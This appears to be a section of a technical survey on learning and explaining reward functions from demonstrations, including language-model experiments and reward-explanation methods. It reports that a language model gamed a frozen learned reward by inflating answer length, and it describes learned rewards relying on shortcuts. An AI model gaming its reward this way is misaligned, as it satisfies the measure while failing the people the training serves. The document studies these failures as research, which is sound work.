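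Behavioural cloning almost always takes less computation than IRL. Villin and colleagues note that solving reinforcement learning problems accounts for most of the computation in any IRL method, and that learning from several environments multiplies this work because each one needs its own optimal policy. In return, an estimated reward makes it easier to adapt when the environment changes, since it requires only new planning, while a clone needs new demonstrations. This is worthwhile if an hour of a skilled operator's time costs more than an hour of simulation.

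### Rewards from a fine-tuned language model

Language models are a hard case for the argument so far. Their transitions are deterministic and never change, so there is no new map to transfer a reward to, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is already equivalent to a form of IRL. Estimating a reward would therefore be worthwhile only if it improved the model in the same environment where it learned to imitate.

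Li and colleagues tested this on four base models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They took 100,000 prompts and answers from Open-Orca, a public dataset in which language models wrote many of the answers, and proceeded in four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on the answers, and save a copy halfway through.
2. Let the finished model write its own answers to the same prompts.
3. Reward each token with log π_SFT − log π_half, the rise in its log-probability over the second half of fine-tuning.
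4. Adjust the probability of each token according to the sum of the rewards from that token to the end, and repeat from step 2.

The halfway copy corrects a bias toward short outputs. Log-probabilities are never positive, so if they were the whole reward, every extra token would lower the total and the model would learn to stop early.

GPT-4o, another language model, compared the results with those of the SFT model. The table gives average win rates over three sets of prompts (AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and LIMA), where 50 per cent means no improvement on SFT. SPIN and GSIL are earlier methods that also train on the demonstrations and the model's own answers.

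| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 53.8 | 54.8 | 55.4 | 57.3 |
| GSIL | 58.6 | 55.2 | 56.0 | 59.4 |
| Same reward, paid in full at the last token | 59.7 | 54.8 | 47.9 | 62.7 |
| Reward for each token | 61.9 | 57.4 | 60.3 | 64.1 |
| Reward for each token, without the halfway copy | 47.4 | 45.7 | 42.5 | 49.2 |

The token-level reward came first on every set of prompts for every model. Li and colleagues also tried adding back the value terms that potential shaping lets them drop. In theory this leaves the best policy unchanged, but it lowered the win rates by 1.8 to 8.9 points because the value estimates are noisy.

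It is less clear that the reward represents what the people or models that wrote the answers wanted. Suppose a half-trained clone in the road example turns left 65 per cent of the time and the finished clone 80 per cent. The reward is log(0.8/0.65) = 0.21 for left and log(0.2/0.35) = −0.56 for right. A learner that maximises this reward always turns left, and one that is also penalised, with weight 1, for moving away from the finished clone turns left on 90 per cent of drives. Both turn left more often than the driver does. Training on the reward moves the model further in the direction fine-tuning was already moving it, which helps if that direction leads to better answers.

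### An eight-feature reward for language models

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) kept the reward separate from the policy and made it small enough to inspect. Their method, PARED, describes each answer by eight numbers: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from a 27-billion-parameter language model, the shares of five topics, and length. A logistic classifier with 44 weights and a constant learns to tell demonstrations from the learner's own answers, using these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability that an answer is a demonstration. The classifier keeps training on recent answers as the learner changes.

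GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, half for adults and half for children, and each audience had its own classifier. The learner was Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, which already had some training in following instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each trained model against this starting model on 400 prompts per audience. The win rates exclude ties and have margins of error of about 3 to 4 points.

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
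|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| Learned reward alone | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| SFT, then learned reward | 85.8% | 65.5% |

With 4,000 demonstrations, SFT beat the learned reward, and combining them beat either alone. With 500, the learned reward alone beat SFT, and running SFT first added almost nothing. This fits the theory that learning a reward from a small class takes less data, though the eight features also contain knowledge that didn't come from the demonstrations, above all the large model's standard for a helpful answer.

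The best method differed between two other tests. On UltraFeedback, another set of prompts, with 4,000 demonstrations by DeepSeek-V3.2, the learned reward alone reached 71.7 per cent, the combination 66.6 and SFT 56.1. With Gemma 3 4B on the original prompts, the combination reached 61.8 per cent, the learned reward alone 51.7 and SFT 50.1.

Wiliński and colleagues also froze the classifier after its first fit. The classifier had given length a positive weight, and the fine-tuned learner exploited this by lengthening its answers from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the classifier scored the learner's answer above a demonstration in about 92 per cent of comparisons, but the win rate was only 58.1 per cent, well below that of SFT alone. With regular refitting, answers stayed near 648 tokens and the win rate was 85.8 per cent.

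Removing length from the features worked nearly as well. The learner then reached 83.7 per cent with the frozen reward and 84.6 with the refitted one, so a fixed reward can be useful if its features offer no easy shortcut. With length included, a learner that skipped SFT still reached 67.0 per cent with the frozen reward, against 72.1 with refitting. But after SFT, a reward that included length helped only as long as it kept changing to correct whatever the learner was currently overdoing. Such a reward is more like the weights in the projection algorithm than a lasting description of what the expert wants.

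### The reward or the extra samples?

Fine-tuning in the main PARED experiment used each of the 4,000 demonstrations once. The reward stage then sampled about 80,000 new answers from the learner, or 20 per demonstration, and the large model scored each for helpfulness and harmlessness. A gain after this stage could come from the learned reward, from the large model's knowledge, or from the learner practising on its own answers. This practice alone can help, because SFT trains a model only to continue text that the expert began, so errors compound when the model continues its own text.

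The learner's new answers add no information about the expert. They show where the learner differs from the expert, but it needs a reward to correct the difference. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the version without the halfway copy drew samples in the same way and ended up worse than SFT, so sampling alone is not enough. Comparing their reward with GSIL, which also trains on the model's own answers, is fairer than comparing it with SFT. Its lead is 2 to 5 points over GSIL and 7 to 14 over SFT.

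Wiliński and colleagues ran a more direct control, with the same number of training steps and samples but with the plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores in place of the learned reward. From the starting model, the plain average did as well as PARED, with 72.4 per cent against 72.1, so the weights learned from demonstrations added nothing measurable. After SFT, the plain average lowered Qwen's win rate from 79.0 to 73.8 per cent, while PARED raised it to 85.8. Since the sampling was the same, that 12-point difference is good evidence for the learned reward. On Gemma, however, the plain average did better, with 75.9 per cent against 61.8 for PARED.

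DPO instead avoids sampling new answers by training on the demonstrations and a stored set of the model's earlier answers. It raised the fine-tuned Qwen model's score to 82.0 per cent, a gain nearly half as large as PARED's 6.8 points, although the two methods' margins of error overlap.

One can also keep the samples fixed and use the reward only to choose among them. Wiliński and colleagues had a 20-billion-parameter model write 16 answers to each prompt, then compared the answer with the highest reward with another picked at random. The highest-reward answer won 58.2 per cent of the time. This gain can only come from the reward and its features, and it is modest, perhaps because the 16 answers were often similar.

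The gains after SFT don't seem to come from closer imitation either. During the reward stage, the fine-tuned Qwen model's win rate improved even as its distance from the demonstrations on the eight features, by a standard measure, rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236. The judge may have rewarded qualities that the demonstrations had only in part, or a style it is biased towards.

Neither language-model study tested rewards in the use where they did best in the random MDPs. Li and colleagues trained on the prompts they had used for fine-tuning, and Wiliński and colleagues fitted a new classifier for each model and dataset. A stricter test would be to fit a reward once, freeze it, and use it to train a different model on a different kind of task, then compare the results with those from a clone and from the plain scores.

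## Is explaining the reward the same problem for all three?

The reward that Wiliński and colleagues fitted used only eight features, so a person could check whether it favoured long answers. Many learned rewards are neural networks, which have no weight labelled "length", so people need another way to find out what these rewards favour. If that task is the same however the learner got its reward, the same explanation methods will work for behavioural cloning, IRL and apprenticeship learning.

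### What an explanation is for

Explaining a reward function means helping a person predict which behaviour it favours and see where it departs from what someone intended. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) similarly defines interpretability as how easily people can understand and diagnose the reward. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) consider an explanation informative if it helps the listener give unseen trajectories about the same average reward as the function does. Their aim is to let people detect conflicts between the function and their own values.

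Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, propose four tests of whether a person has understood a robot's reward:

- Free response: the person describes what the robot takes into account and how much each factor matters.
- Feature selection: the person picks the relevant features from a list and weights them.
- Preference: the person picks the best of several trajectories.
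- Best demonstration: the person demonstrates what they think is the best behaviour, and loses marks in proportion to the reward it misses.

An explanation of a policy, by contrast, should help someone predict actions. For example, "It turns left on 80 per cent of drives" explains a policy. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, illustrate the difference with an example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. A friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict the turns but can predict that they will arrive at the airport. Michaud and colleagues expect the gap between predicting actions and predicting outcomes to widen, because more capable agents will have more complicated policies while the goals people give them stay about as complicated.

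Watching a trained policy is also an unreliable way to check a reward, since bad behaviour may come from either the reward or the training. Policies still need their own explanations, because imperfect training can introduce faults that the reward doesn't contain.

### The argument for a single problem

The argument that all three families face the same problem has three steps:

1. Each family yields a reward function on the same MDP\R, or can be made to yield one. IRL returns a reward, the logarithm of a clone's action probabilities gives another, and most apprenticeship algorithms compute reward weights as they run.
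2. An explainer needs only the function. It can look up the reward for any state and action without seeing the demonstrations or the training code.
3. The function is hard to explain for the same reasons whichever method produced it.

Work on explaining rewards usually starts with an already learned reward. According to Michaud and colleagues, for example, Russell and Santos's *Explaining Reward Functions in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) fitted decision trees to a given reward function and measured which features mattered most, both in single states and across the whole environment. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) classes this as post hoc explanation, as opposed to intrinsic approaches, which build a reward out of readable parts from the start.

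Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, say their method only needs to be able to evaluate the reward, whatever its internal structure and whichever algorithm learned it. They tested the method on rewards from adversarial IRL and on rewards learned from comparisons between trajectories, but not on rewards from behavioural cloning or apprenticeship learning. *RewardExplainer* (2026) also uses the reward function's outputs. It trains a language model to explain another model's reward by checking how the scores respond when the inputs change.

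The third step rests on four difficulties, one of which is that the function may be opaque. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes most of them as black boxes that output a score or a critique without an understandable explanation. A cloned policy is usually a neural network too, so its log-probabilities are no easier to interpret. Apprenticeship learning can produce a reward that is easier to understand if it uses a short list of named features. But Sanneman and Shah point out that people may struggle to keep many weights in mind, or to work out from the weights what to do.

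Someone supervising a robot may also have a second task to do while receiving the explanation, and Sanneman and Shah expect this to reduce understanding whatever form the explanation takes. The remaining two difficulties are that many rewards are equivalent and that the behaviour a reward favours depends on the transition probabilities. The road example shows how they combine.

### Two explanations of the same drives

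Suppose a learner has recovered the road reward, which gives 1.39 for driving the coast road and 0 for everything else. A listener hears instead that "it likes turning left", which would be the right explanation of the turn reward. The two rewards differ only by potential shaping on the original map, where they favour the same drives. The listener's scores on Sanneman and Shah's tests would be as follows, before and after roadworks swap the two roads:

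| Test | Original map | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Free response | 0 | 0 |
| Feature selection | 0 | 0 |
| Preference | 1 | 0 |
| Best demonstration | 1 | 0 |

On the original map, the listener names the wrong feature but picks the right drive. After the swap, the listener turns left onto the motorway and earns 0 out of a possible 1.39. Testing only behaviour on the original map would have missed the misunderstanding.

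Whether this misunderstanding matters depends on how someone will use the reward. Jenner and Gleave recommend treating two rewards as equivalent if they lead to the same behaviour in the intended application. "It likes turning left" and "it likes the coast road" are equally good explanations for an engineer who will only train a driver on the original map, but only one is right if the map may change.

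Choosing the simplest equivalent reward doesn't show which reward the driver has. Jenner and Gleave prefer rewards that are zero, or nearly zero, almost everywhere. In the road example, the turn reward, the road reward and the motorway penalty each have a single non-zero entry, so they are equally simple by this measure. An explainer could start from the clone's log-probabilities, simplify them on the original map and conclude that "it likes the coast road". This would sound like a discovery about the driver, but the explainer could just as easily have concluded that it likes the left turn.

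Another way to explain a reward is to show the behaviour it favours, which Sanneman and Shah call a policy-space technique. The listener must then infer the reward from demonstrations, as an IRL algorithm does, and faces the same ambiguity. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) studied summaries that show an agent's behaviour in a few informative states. Earlier methods had chosen the states assuming that viewers infer a reward from what they see, and Lage and colleagues added a model of viewers who imitate the behaviour instead. A viewer of the coast drives who infers a reward might decide that the driver likes the sea, while one who imitates would learn to turn left at that junction. More drives on the original map wouldn't show either viewer which explanation is right, but one typical drive after the swap would be good evidence.

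### Rewards from a clone

One objection to calling this the same problem for all three is that a clone's reward only restates its policy. A soft-optimal planner that uses the clone's log-probabilities as its reward behaves just as the clone does, so explaining that reward tells the listener nothing that explaining the policy wouldn't.

Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, offer a better reward of this kind. They compare the clone's action probabilities, q, with those of a prior policy p that the user chooses:

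r(s, a) = α log( q(a | s) / p(a | s) ),

where α is the temperature. If α is 1 and the prior policy tosses a coin at the junction, a left turn earns log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 and a right turn earns log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. Driving on earns 0 on both roads, because it is the only action there.

Watson and colleagues prove that this reward is a shaped version of the expert's true reward if the clone is the soft-optimal policy for that true reward. Their result agrees with the formula of Cao and colleagues, which Belomestny and colleagues also derive. Like that formula, it doesn't determine whether the driver likes the turn or the road.

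Watson and colleagues also design the clone to fall back on the prior policy in states that no demonstration reached. The reward is then zero in those states, while in demonstrated states it is positive for the expert's usual actions and negative for unusual ones. A plain log-probability doesn't distinguish states where the expert avoided an action from states with no data.

This lets an explanation cover more than the clone's choices. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) uses the same reward to fine-tune large robot models, and describes it as encouraging the robot to follow the demonstrations and return to them after straying. Someone who knows this can predict that the robot will try to return to the demonstrations, even from states where the clone would act at random.

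That prediction depends on how the planner uses the reward. If the planner penalises departures from the prior policy with the same weight α as in the formula, the prior cancels out and every state has a value of zero, as under the plain log-policy reward. No state is then worth returning to, and the best policy is again the clone. With a smaller penalty, states where the clone has a clear preference become worth more than states where it falls back on the prior policy, so the agent has a reason to go back. Watson and colleagues' algorithm has a separate temperature for this stage of training.

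The objection therefore narrows the claim but doesn't defeat it. An explainer can work on a clone's reward, and an accurate explanation would be "it favours doing what the driver did, in the places where the driver did it". This is useful because the listener then knows not to expect a preference for the coast after the swap. But explaining a reward doesn't always go deeper than explaining a policy.

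### Apprenticeship learning without a usable reward

Apprenticeship learning is a harder case for the argument because it may leave nothing in the reward to explain. In the road example, the projection algorithm matches the driver and stops with a reward weight of zero. A correct explanation would say that this reward favours nothing, yet the learner turns left on 80 per cent of drives.

The weights from earlier rounds don't help explain the reward, because their signs depend on the policy the learner started with, so two learners can end up behaving identically while explanations based on those weights contradict each other. The linear programme of Syed, Bowling and Schapire has no weights to explain.

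One could try to explain a mixture one policy at a time, since every policy after the starting one is the best policy for its own weights. The driving simulator that Abbeel and Ng used has 15 features, so a mixture may need as many as 16 policies. The listener would then have to combine up to 16 sets of weights using a list of probabilities, and no single set describes what the whole mixture achieves.

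The reward is easier to explain if the designer picks a single policy from the list, as Abbeel and Ng did in their driving experiments, because the weights that produced that policy describe what it maximises. The learner that imitated the nasty driver had a positive weight on collisions, so anyone who checked the weights could have seen the danger. These weights explain the learner's behaviour, though, and may not reflect what the expert wanted.

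We can still construct a reward for a mixture, either by turning it into an ordinary policy and taking logarithms or by running IRL on the learner's own behaviour. In the road example, the first method gives the clone's reward again. Each method comes from another family, and the resulting reward describes an imitation of the driver rather than the driver.

Explaining the reward is not the same problem for all three families, because some apprenticeship methods produce no informative reward to explain. The same explainers apply to any informative reward function, whichever family produced it. But a method's family doesn't always determine whether its reward is informative. GAIL comes from IRL, yet in the road example it ends with the same reward for every pair, and an explainer can do no more with that than with a reward of zero.

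### What the method and its data add

Even the weaker claim needs some qualification, because the numbers alone don't show which of them rest on evidence. After the landslide, a left turn ends at a barrier where the driver can only wait. Suppose that the learned reward for waiting there is zero. Different methods produce that zero for different reasons:

| How the learner got its reward | Why waiting at the barrier earns zero |
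|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's linear programme | No margin depends on the barrier, so the penalty on non-zero rewards sets it to zero |
| Maximum-entropy IRL with one feature for each road | No feature describes the barrier |
| GenPQR with waiting as the reference action | The user fixed the reward for waiting at zero |
| Watson and colleagues' clone | Without demonstrations, the clone falls back on the prior policy |

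An explainer that only evaluates the function would report the same indifference to the barrier in all four cases, but none of the cases is evidence that the driver wouldn't mind being stuck.

Some explainers do use the training data. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) explains why a language model's reward is high for a particular response by finding similar examples among the comparisons that trained it. According to the paper, the explanation can be inaccurate if even the nearest example is far away. A large distance also suggests that the reward itself is a guess. This would apply to the reward for driving near a barrier, because none of the 100 recorded drives comes close to one.

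Knowing the data also helps people decide what to check. Michaud and colleagues describe a car that learns to reward braking when the dashboard brake indicator is lit, because the indicator came on whenever the human driver braked. An explainer could find the mistake from the reward function alone, by comparing the reward for braking with the indicator on and off. But there are thousands of such comparisons, and someone who knew that braking and the indicator always went together in the data would try this one early.

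How much the history matters depends on who the explanation is for. The driver knows how they feel about waiting at a barrier, so they can object to the zero without knowing where it came from. An engineer who has never met the driver can't check the zero that way, and needs to know the method and the data to see that it is a default.

The method also matters for predicting behaviour, because it determines which planner is paired with the reward. The projection algorithm pairs a weight of 0.8 on the coast road with an optimal planner, which always turns left. Maximum-entropy IRL pairs the same weight with a soft-optimal planner, which turns left on 69 per cent of drives. A listener who has only the reward function and the map can tell that a coast drive scores higher than a motorway drive, but not how often the learner will choose it.

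Training adds further uncertainty. Jenner and Gleave note that potential shaping can make a reward easier or harder to optimise, so an agent trained on the original reward may behave differently from one trained on the simpler version shown to users. Li and colleagues saw such a difference when they added value terms to their token rewards.

The families also differ in what a designer can do before training. IRL and apprenticeship learning let the designer choose readable features for the reward, as Wiliński and colleagues did. *Sailing by the Stars* gives the example of ArmoRM, a reward model for language models that scores qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity separately. Its explanations can only refer to the qualities its designers chose. Behavioural cloning has no reward features to choose. Its designer can choose a readable policy, such as a small decision tree, but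 any reward derived from that policy will be in terms of the expert's actions.

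## Methods for explaining a recovered reward

The main techniques for explaining a learned reward date from 2020 to 2024, and newer work has turned to language models and to robots that ask for help. A technique that needs only the values of the reward function works for all three families, whereas one that also needs a policy or named features may not. A technique may give different explanations of two equivalent rewards. On the original map in the road example, the turn reward (1.39 for turning left) and the road reward (1.39 for driving the coast road) differ only by potential shaping. If a technique explains them differently, at least part of its explanation depends on something that can't be determined from the 100 drives.

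### Simplifying the reward before showing it

In 2022 Jenner and Gleave found a use for the fact that many rewards lead to the same behaviour. Their method searches for the equivalent reward that is easiest to read, and displays that one instead of the original. The search runs over potentials Φ:

minimise J(r′) over Φ, where r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

J is a cost function that should be low for readable rewards. Jenner and Gleave tried two kinds. The sparsity cost averages |r′| or log(1 + |r′|) over transitions, which favours rewards that are close to zero almost everywhere. The smoothness cost applies the same formulas to the change in reward from one step to the next, which favours rewards that follow a steady trend. Gradient descent then finds the potential, which is a table in small problems and usually a neural network in larger ones.

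Suppose the method starts from the clone's log-probabilities in the road example, which are −0.22 for left, −1.61 for right and 0 on both roads. Their absolute values add up to 1.83. Shaping can't change the difference of 1.39 between the totals for the two drives, so the sum can't fall below 1.39. The turn reward and the road reward both reach this minimum, as does any reward that splits the 1.39 between the turn and the road.

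The logarithmic version breaks some of these ties. An even split has a cost of 1.05, while a reward with a single non-zero entry has a cost of 0.87. But rewards with a single non-zero entry, such as the turn reward and the road reward, still tie with each other. The smoothness cost is lowest for an even split, such as 0.69 for the left turn and 0.69 for the coast road, because the reward then stays constant during each drive. Jenner and Gleave suggest showing users the best reward under each cost and letting them choose. In this example the user would see several incompatible accounts of the driver, all of which the data allow.

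Jenner and Gleave first tested the method on known rewards that they had disguised. In a 10 by 10 grid, one reward was 1 on a goal square and 0 elsewhere. They added shaping based on either the distance to the goal or random potentials, and the method recovered something close to the original reward. It also worked for a reward that favoured a diagonal path to the goal.

Learned rewards were much harder to make readable. A reward learned by adversarial IRL remained difficult to read after simplification, and it differed from the true reward even more than one learned from comparisons between trajectories. Jenner and Gleave conclude that these algorithms had not simply learned a complicated but valid version of the true reward. In mountain car, a standard task in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill, the method made rewards learned from comparisons noticeably simpler. Some noise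 remained, which they think reflects real errors in the learned reward, so a failure to simplify can be a sign of such errors.

The method works unchanged on a reward from any family because it only evaluates the reward function. If the projection algorithm ends with a reward of zero, the simplified reward is also zero. Equivalent rewards have the same set of simplest rewards, but when several tie, the starting point can affect which one the search finds. Doubling the reward doubles the simplified reward because Jenner and Gleave chose to preserve scale.

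A display of the simplified reward can still mislead someone who plans to change the map. A shaped reward depends on the next state, but a picture of the transitions possible on the original map hides this. If the method has moved the turn reward's 1.39 onto the coast road, the picture looks just like a picture of the road reward.

### Finding which inputs matter

Attribution methods measure how much each input affects the output. In 2020, Michaud and colleagues applied two of them to rewards. A gradient saliency map shows how quickly the reward changes as each input changes slightly. An occlusion map comes from blurring one region of an image at a time and recording the effect on the reward. Michaud and colleagues used these maps to form hypotheses about what affected a reward, then tested the hypotheses on handmade inputs.

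The researchers trained neural networks to predict the true reward on transitions from an expert policy, instead of inferring the reward from demonstrations. This ought to be easier, but some of the networks still learned strange rules.

In one small gridworld, the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block, which appeared at random in one of two corners. Computing this reward properly means finding the block in the image before the move and checking whether the agent covers it afterwards. The saliency maps showed that the network relied almost entirely on the image after the move. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network was using a shortcut. The agent hides the block when it reaches it, so the network could output 1 whenever no block was visible and 0 otherwise.

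The handmade images confirmed this. When the block was removed, the network gave a reward close to 1. With two blocks, one of which the agent had just reached, it gave almost 0 instead of 1, and with many blocks it gave a negative reward. An agent trained on this reward would try to reach any object that made the goals disappear.

In a world with a goal in both corners, the same network output the wrong rewards, about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly below 0 otherwise. But reaching a goal still earned more than not reaching one, and agents trained on these rewards did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true ones.

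Michaud and colleagues found a similar accident in Atari games, where the true reward was 1 for each scoring event. In Breakout, the maps highlighted the ball. In Seaquest, they highlighted the score display, which changes at the moment the agent earns a reward. The Breakout display changes one step later, so it did not help predict the reward. The table gives the true returns of agents trained on each reward, where the learned rewards came from networks trained with the score visible.

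| Game | Score display | Agent trained on true reward | Agent trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Visible | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | Visible | 1,746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934.0 | 540.0 |

Removing the display made the Seaquest reward much noisier, as expected from the maps. But the agent trained on that reward lost 24 per cent of its return, while the agent trained on the true reward lost 47 per cent. The maps correctly showed what the network relied on, but were a poor guide to how much that mattered for behaviour.

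The reason is that attribution treats every change in output as equally important. Multiplying a reward by 100 multiplies all its gradients by 100 and changes no decision, while a tiny change that swaps the best and second-best states can change the whole policy. Potential shaping can also change the gradients without changing any decision. In the road example, with one input for a left turn and another for the coast road, attribution gives all the credit to the turn under the turn reward and to the road under the road reward. Simplifying the reward first, as Jenner and Gleave recommend, removes such differences unless several simplified rewards tie.

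Occlusion works on any function with suitable inputs, while gradient maps also require the function to be differentiable. A neural network trained by behavioural cloning meets both conditions, but a map of its log-probabilities shows what the network responds to when it chooses an action, rather than what a reward depends on. For a weighted sum of features, as in apprenticeship learning, the gradient with respect to the features is the list of weights, so a gradient map adds no information beyond the weights themselves. RewardExplainer is a recent related method that uses a language model.

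### Comparing a trajectory with an alternative

People often explain a choice by comparing it with something that could have happened instead. In 2024 Wehner and colleagues used such comparisons to explain rewards. Each explanation shows two short trajectories from the same state, the one the agent followed and a counterfactual, with the average reward per step for each. If a car averages a reward of 4 per step for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the next lane, a viewer might guess that the reward penalises swerving.

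Any trajectory has many possible alternatives, so the method scores each one on six criteria and adds the scores with adjustable weights. Wehner and colleagues tried 30 random sets of weights. The last column gives the set that produced the most informative explanations in their main test.

| Criterion | What scores well | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference in average reward | 0.98 |
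| Proximity | Similar positions, actions and surroundings | 0.98 |
| Sparsity | Short trajectories | 0.85 |
| Diversity | Unlike the explanations already shown | 0.58 |
| State importance | A start where the policy strongly favours some actions | 0.53 |
| Realisticness | A high reward for the counterfactual, since a trained policy would seek one | 0.30 |

Wehner and colleagues found that the validity criterion tends to conflict with proximity and sparsity, probably because longer and less similar trajectories can differ more in reward.

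One of their two search algorithms adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which uses random trials to explore possible sequences of actions. The other departs from the original trajectory a few times and then follows the agent's policy. Tree search found better explanations by the six criteria, with an average score of 1.44 against 1.32, but took about 15 seconds per explanation, compared with 5 for the other algorithm. Random alternatives scored 1.10.

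The test used a reward learned by adversarial IRL from 1,000 expert trajectories in a gridworld where the agent rescues seven people from a burning building. A neural network stood in for the human viewer. It was trained on 800 explanations, described by 46 features such as the distance to the nearest person, and used to predict average rewards for new trajectories. Predictions were most accurate with explanations from tree search and far less accurate with random ones. Even with the best explanations, the correlation between predicted and actual rewards was at most 0.60, so the predictions accounted for no more than 36 per cent of the variation in actual rewards.

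That is a modest result for a viewer who has studied 800 examples, and few people would look at so many. The learned reward is partly responsible, because it was noisy and often differed between situations that looked alike. The ranking of the criteria may not carry over to people. Across the 30 sets of weights, a greater emphasis on short trajectories did little for the network, but it might help people, who can keep track of only a few differences at once. Wehner and colleagues tested one reward in one environment and recommend a study with human users.

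Equivalent rewards can give different explanations, depending on where the trajectories stop. Shaping adds the same amount to two trajectories that start and end in the same states. If they end in different states, the difference in their rewards changes by the difference in potential between those states. The table compares a left turn with a right turn in the road example, first for trajectories that stop after the turn and then for trajectories that continue to the end of the drive.

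| Reward | Difference per step, turn only | Difference per step, whole drive |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Half turn, half road | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Road | 0 | 0.69 |

All three rewards give the same answer for whole drives, but not for fragments. The sparsity criterion favours fragments, and those from tree search averaged fewer than three steps in 75-step episodes. Wehner and colleagues measured success by correlation, which is unaffected by the scale of a reward or any constant added to it, but is affected by potential shaping.

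Besides the reward function, this method also needs a policy trained on the reward and an environment that it can reset to earlier states. Behavioural cloning provides a policy, but someone has to supply the simulator. If apprenticeship learning produces a mixture of policies, someone has to convert it into a single policy first. If the final reward is zero, every alternative scores the same as the original.

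### Building a reward that people can read

A reward is easier to explain if it is learned in a readable form. Wehner and colleagues list earlier work that learned rewards as decision trees or logical formulas, and warn that this can reduce performance. A decision tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions about a situation to assign it a reward. The road reward needs only one question, whether the car is on the coast road.

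A tree can also be a simplified copy of an existing reward. According to Michaud and colleagues, Russell and Santos trusted such a copy's explanation if it ranked the features in much the same order in single states as across all states. Michaud and colleagues object that a copy may leave out the faults that a safety check is meant to find. Jenner and Gleave add that such a copy usually isn't equivalent to the original, unlike a reward that has only been shaped.

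Fitting a decision tree to the recovered reward works for any family of methods, but the result depends on which of the equivalent rewards the tree copies. A tree that copies the clone's log-probabilities would split on whether the car is turning left, so it would describe the policy.

Choosing named features before training is different because it limits which rewards the learner can find. Cloning doesn't allow this choice. A designer who allows only features of roads has ruled out the turn reward. The explanation is stable, but partly because the designer has assumed the answer. Named features still make some faults easy to spot, such as the positive weight on length that Wiliński and colleagues found in their language-model reward.

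### Which explanations people understand

A readable reward may still have too many parts for someone to take in. In 2021, Sanneman and Shah proposed tests of this for rewards that are weighted sums of features. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reported the results of experiments with people that compared a broad range of explanation techniques. As the number of features grew, people needed more mental effort and understood the reward less. Giving them the reward information directly worked well regardless of the number of features, but giving all or nearly all of it was associated with a higher workload. Abstractions, which group related features together, supported understanding better than any other indirect technique. With complex rewards, they were also associated with less effort, and people rated them more highly.

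Sanneman's doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), extended the experiments to people who had several tasks to do at once or several robots to deal with. The results again suggested a trade-off between complete information and effort, and abstractions were again promising if they suited the task and the user. A separate analysis in the thesis found that agreement between a person and a robot has two components: whether they share the same features and weights, and whether they would choose the same behaviour. On the original map, the listener who mistook the road reward for the turn reward agreed with the robot about behaviour but not about features.

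Designers made the abstractions in the earlier experiments by hand. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, generated them automatically. Let X be the features of a situation, Y its reward and Z the group that the explanation puts it in. The information bottleneck method chooses the groups that maximise

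I(Y; Z) − βI(X; Z).

The first term is the number of bits the group gives about the reward. The second is the number of bits it keeps about the features, which measures how complex the explanation is. A higher β produces fewer, broader groups that combine situations with similar rewards.

Suppose a city has four equally common kinds of road, with rewards of 1.4, 1.2, 0.2 and 0. Naming the kind of road takes 2 bits and gives the reward exactly. Saying only whether a road is "good" (worth about 1.3) or "poor" (worth about 0.1) takes 1 bit and leaves an average error of 0.1. Putting all the roads in one group takes no bits but raises the average error to 0.6. Most people who were also busy with something else would probably prefer the two groups.

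Sanneman and colleagues tested whether these quantities match people's experience in two tasks, navigating a grid and collecting coloured samples. People reported a higher workload in both tasks when the explanations were more complex, and they understood the features less well when the implied reward had larger errors. Larger errors also went with poorer judgements about behaviour in the grid task. They did not in the colour task, where the explanations were harder to display, so a good abstraction can still fail if it is displayed badly.

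The findings should apply to any reward with named features and weights, including those from Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship algorithm. A behavioural clone's log-probabilities would first have to be described in terms of such features. Potential shaping changes both a direct list of weights and an abstraction, because both depend on the individual rewards. Rescaling the reward doesn't have to change the abstraction's groups, because situations with similar rewards remain similar relative to the others.

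### Using explanations to correct the reward

Someone who knows what the reward should be can do more than try to understand an explanation. They can reject it. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, built a learning method called REVEALE around this. It starts from trajectories that someone has ranked from better to worse, instead of expert demonstrations, and proceeds as follows:

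1. Use Bayesian IRL to find how probable each reward is, given the rankings.
2. Take the most probable reward and explain it in a set of test states, by giving its value and the influence of each feature.
3. Ask a human tester to approve or reject each explanation.
4. After a rejection, show the explanation from another plausible reward and ask which of the two is closer to the correct reasoning. A tester who can state the correct influences may do that instead.
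5. Update the probabilities and repeat until every explanation passes.

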